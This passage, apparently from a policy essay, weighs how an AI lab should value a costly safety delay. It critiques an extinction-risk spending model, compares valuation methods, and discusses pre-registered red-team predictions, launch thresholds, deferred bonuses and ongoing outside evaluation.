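The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's own assumptions. Ten years of such spending adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. By his valuation, the life an average person would have left after ten years is worth about 120 years of income today, so cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about 0.4 years of income, roughly a quarter of what the programme would cost. The likely cause is that the model measures spending as a share of a ten-year period but measures the value of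 life in single years. With both in years, the best level of spending in the main example is zero, and it rises above zero only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is probably too high as well.

This problem does not affect the value Jones places on reducing the risk. Spending 1% of GDP for one year, about $310 billion, would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 12,000. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He could still be right, because the first few billion dollars may do far more good per dollar than his formula assumes. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the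 distant future.

On the same valuation, counting only American lives, the imaginary lab's $500 million delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about one in 7 million. Nobody could measure such a small effect. An opponent could equally claim that the delay raises the risk by the same amount, because it lets a less careful rival take the lead. When the possible loss is this large, the delay's value depends almost entirely on whether it raises or lowers the risk.

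| Method | What it needs | What it misses | How someone could rig it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | The cost and the size of the loss | Whether the delay achieves the reduction | Assume a larger loss |
| Risk model | A probability for every step | Routes to disaster that nobody imagined | Shade several guesses in the same direction |
| Near misses | Complete logs and a severity score | Faults that nobody noticed | Stop looking, or log trivial events |
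| Insurance | An insurer that understands the risk | Damage above the policy limit | Buy cover from an insurer the lab owns |
| Willingness to pay | A value of life and an effect on the risk | Whether extra spending would work | Claim a tiny effect that nobody can test |

### False precision

Leaving the averted loss out of a review because these estimates are so uncertain, as a sceptical manager might prefer, in effect values the loss at exactly zero. Zero is harder to defend than an uncertain estimate, because nobody at the imaginary lab believes that the repairs have no chance of preventing an attack.

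Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, someone can find the mistake. If a report predicts only a "significant" rise, whoever wrote it can explain away almost any result.

The manager has a point about single figures. A slide that says the delay is worth $500 million leaves out the range, $31 million to $8 billion, and people may remember only that figure. The lab should report the range and say which guess would change the decision. It can then work out what better information is worth. Suppose the benefit of the delay is equally likely to be $200 million or $800 million (both invented), and a quick test of the safeguards would show which. Without the test, the lab expects to gain nothing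 by waiting, since the average benefit, $500 million, equals the cost. With the test, the lab can wait only when the benefit is $800 million, and gains $300 million half the time. The test is therefore worth up to $150 million, so the lab should run it even if it costs several million dollars.

### Claiming credit for any disaster

The opposite objection is that safety teams can claim to have averted any disaster they like. If no attack happens after the delay, that proves very little about whether the delay helped, because there was a 98% chance of no attack even without it. On average, a lab would have to make a hundred such decisions, at a total cost of $50 billion, to avert one $50 billion attack.

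The safety team can write down beforehand what it expects the delay to change. It might predict that testers, who now get past the safeguards in 40 of 100 attempts, will succeed in no more than 20 of 100 after six weeks. If they still succeed in 38, the lab should record that the delay failed, whether or not an attack ever comes. The team should also state in advance how many attempts testers will make and what tools they may use, so that it can't keep testing until it gets a result it likes.

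Small tests are not enough to measure a model's success rate reliably. Anterola and colleagues show that when a model succeeds in two of ten trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A fall from four successes to two in ten trials could easily be chance, but with 100 trials, a fall from 40 to 20 very probably is not.

These tests check only the first step of the risk model. To check the later steps, forecasters can predict events outside the lab. One of the ransomware models predicts that each criminal will launch many more attacks once AI systems can solve every task in a particular hacking test, and security companies should be able to see such a rise. Murray, Barrett and colleagues plan to register some of their predictions in advance. They warn that it will be hard to tell how much of any rise AI caused, because both AI and crime are changing quickly.

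### Changing the review

Better estimates won't help if decision-makers can ignore them. Several changes to the review could give later benefits more weight, though the evidence is stronger for some changes than for others.

One option is a protected budget, which managers can't cut to meet a quarterly target. OpenAI's 20% pledge shows how easily such a promise can fail if it doesn't state how much a team will get each year. In disaster policy, a formula set the funding for BRIC grants, which avoided a yearly political fight, but FEMA still tried to end the programme. Neither case shows whether protected money lowers risk, and a fixed budget can also protect poor projects. A lab could reduce that danger by protecting the total and making safety projects compete for it.

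Tests that can block a launch have more direct evidence behind them. In April 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had reached the "High" level for hacking in its safety policy, so it added safeguards and restricted some access. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the result did not automatically require any action. Anthropic limited access to the model anyway. The comparison shows that a threshold can lead to action, but not that a lab without one will be careless or that the added safeguards prevented any attacks.

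*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. Depending on the type of risk, between 51% and 78% agreed that third-party limits that halt development or release would be effective. The survey assumed that the law would require the measures and competent regulators would enforce them. It collected opinions about what would work and did not measure results, and only about 8% of the experts worked in industry.

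A lab could also review each major decision after one year and again after three. The best evidence for this comes from product tests, such as Facebook's experiment with its quality filters, where the result after two years contradicted the result after one month. The first review could check the cost as well as the benefit. If three-quarters of the imaginary lab's lost sales had only been postponed, the delay would have cost $125 million, and a quarter-point reduction in the risk would have justified it. By the third year, the lab could see whether the repairs still worked and whether attackers had switched to other models. It would need to review the delays it refused as well as those it approved, or it would never find out when it had been too careless. People who did not make the original decision should conduct the reviews, using the predictions written at the time.

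Banks have tried to make their managers think further ahead by paying bonuses late. After the 2008 financial crisis, British rules made the most senior bankers wait up to eight years for part of their bonuses, so that a bank could withhold the money if their decisions went wrong. In October 2025 regulators cut this to four years and allowed the first payments after one year instead of three, partly to make Britain more competitive. If a loss now appears in year six, the bank will already have paid the full bonus and would have to claim the money back.

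The financial crisis gives some reason to doubt that pay is enough. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in a 2011 study that banks did no better in the crisis, and may have done worse, if their chief executives' wealth was more closely tied to shareholders' interests. The executives had kept their shares and lost large sums, which suggests that they did not see the danger coming. The study looked mainly at shareholdings, so it isn't a direct test of deferred bonuses. But it suggests that deferral works best on managers who know about a risk and expect to leave before it matters, and less well on those who don't believe in the risk. If only a catastrophe could cancel a bonus, almost every manager would be paid in full, so missed repairs and concealed near misses should count too.

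Outside evaluators could keep testing a model for as long as people use it, which would catch harms that appear only after launch. Williams and Scurrell note that regulators keep checking aircraft after certifying them and that drug makers must track side effects after approval. Continuous checks are therefore practical in other industries, though a chatbot may change every month, whereas a drug stays the same for decades. By contrast, only 9% of AI health tools registered with the American drug regulator have a plan for monitoring them in use. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 62–87% of experts thought that outside audits before launch would be effective, and 70–91% favoured sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

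Complaints about short testing periods suggest that evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill may avoid awkward findings. For the imaginary lab, an evaluator would be most useful if its contract guaranteed several years of access, a fee that did not depend on the results, and the right to publish whether the safeguards had improved as the safety team predicted.
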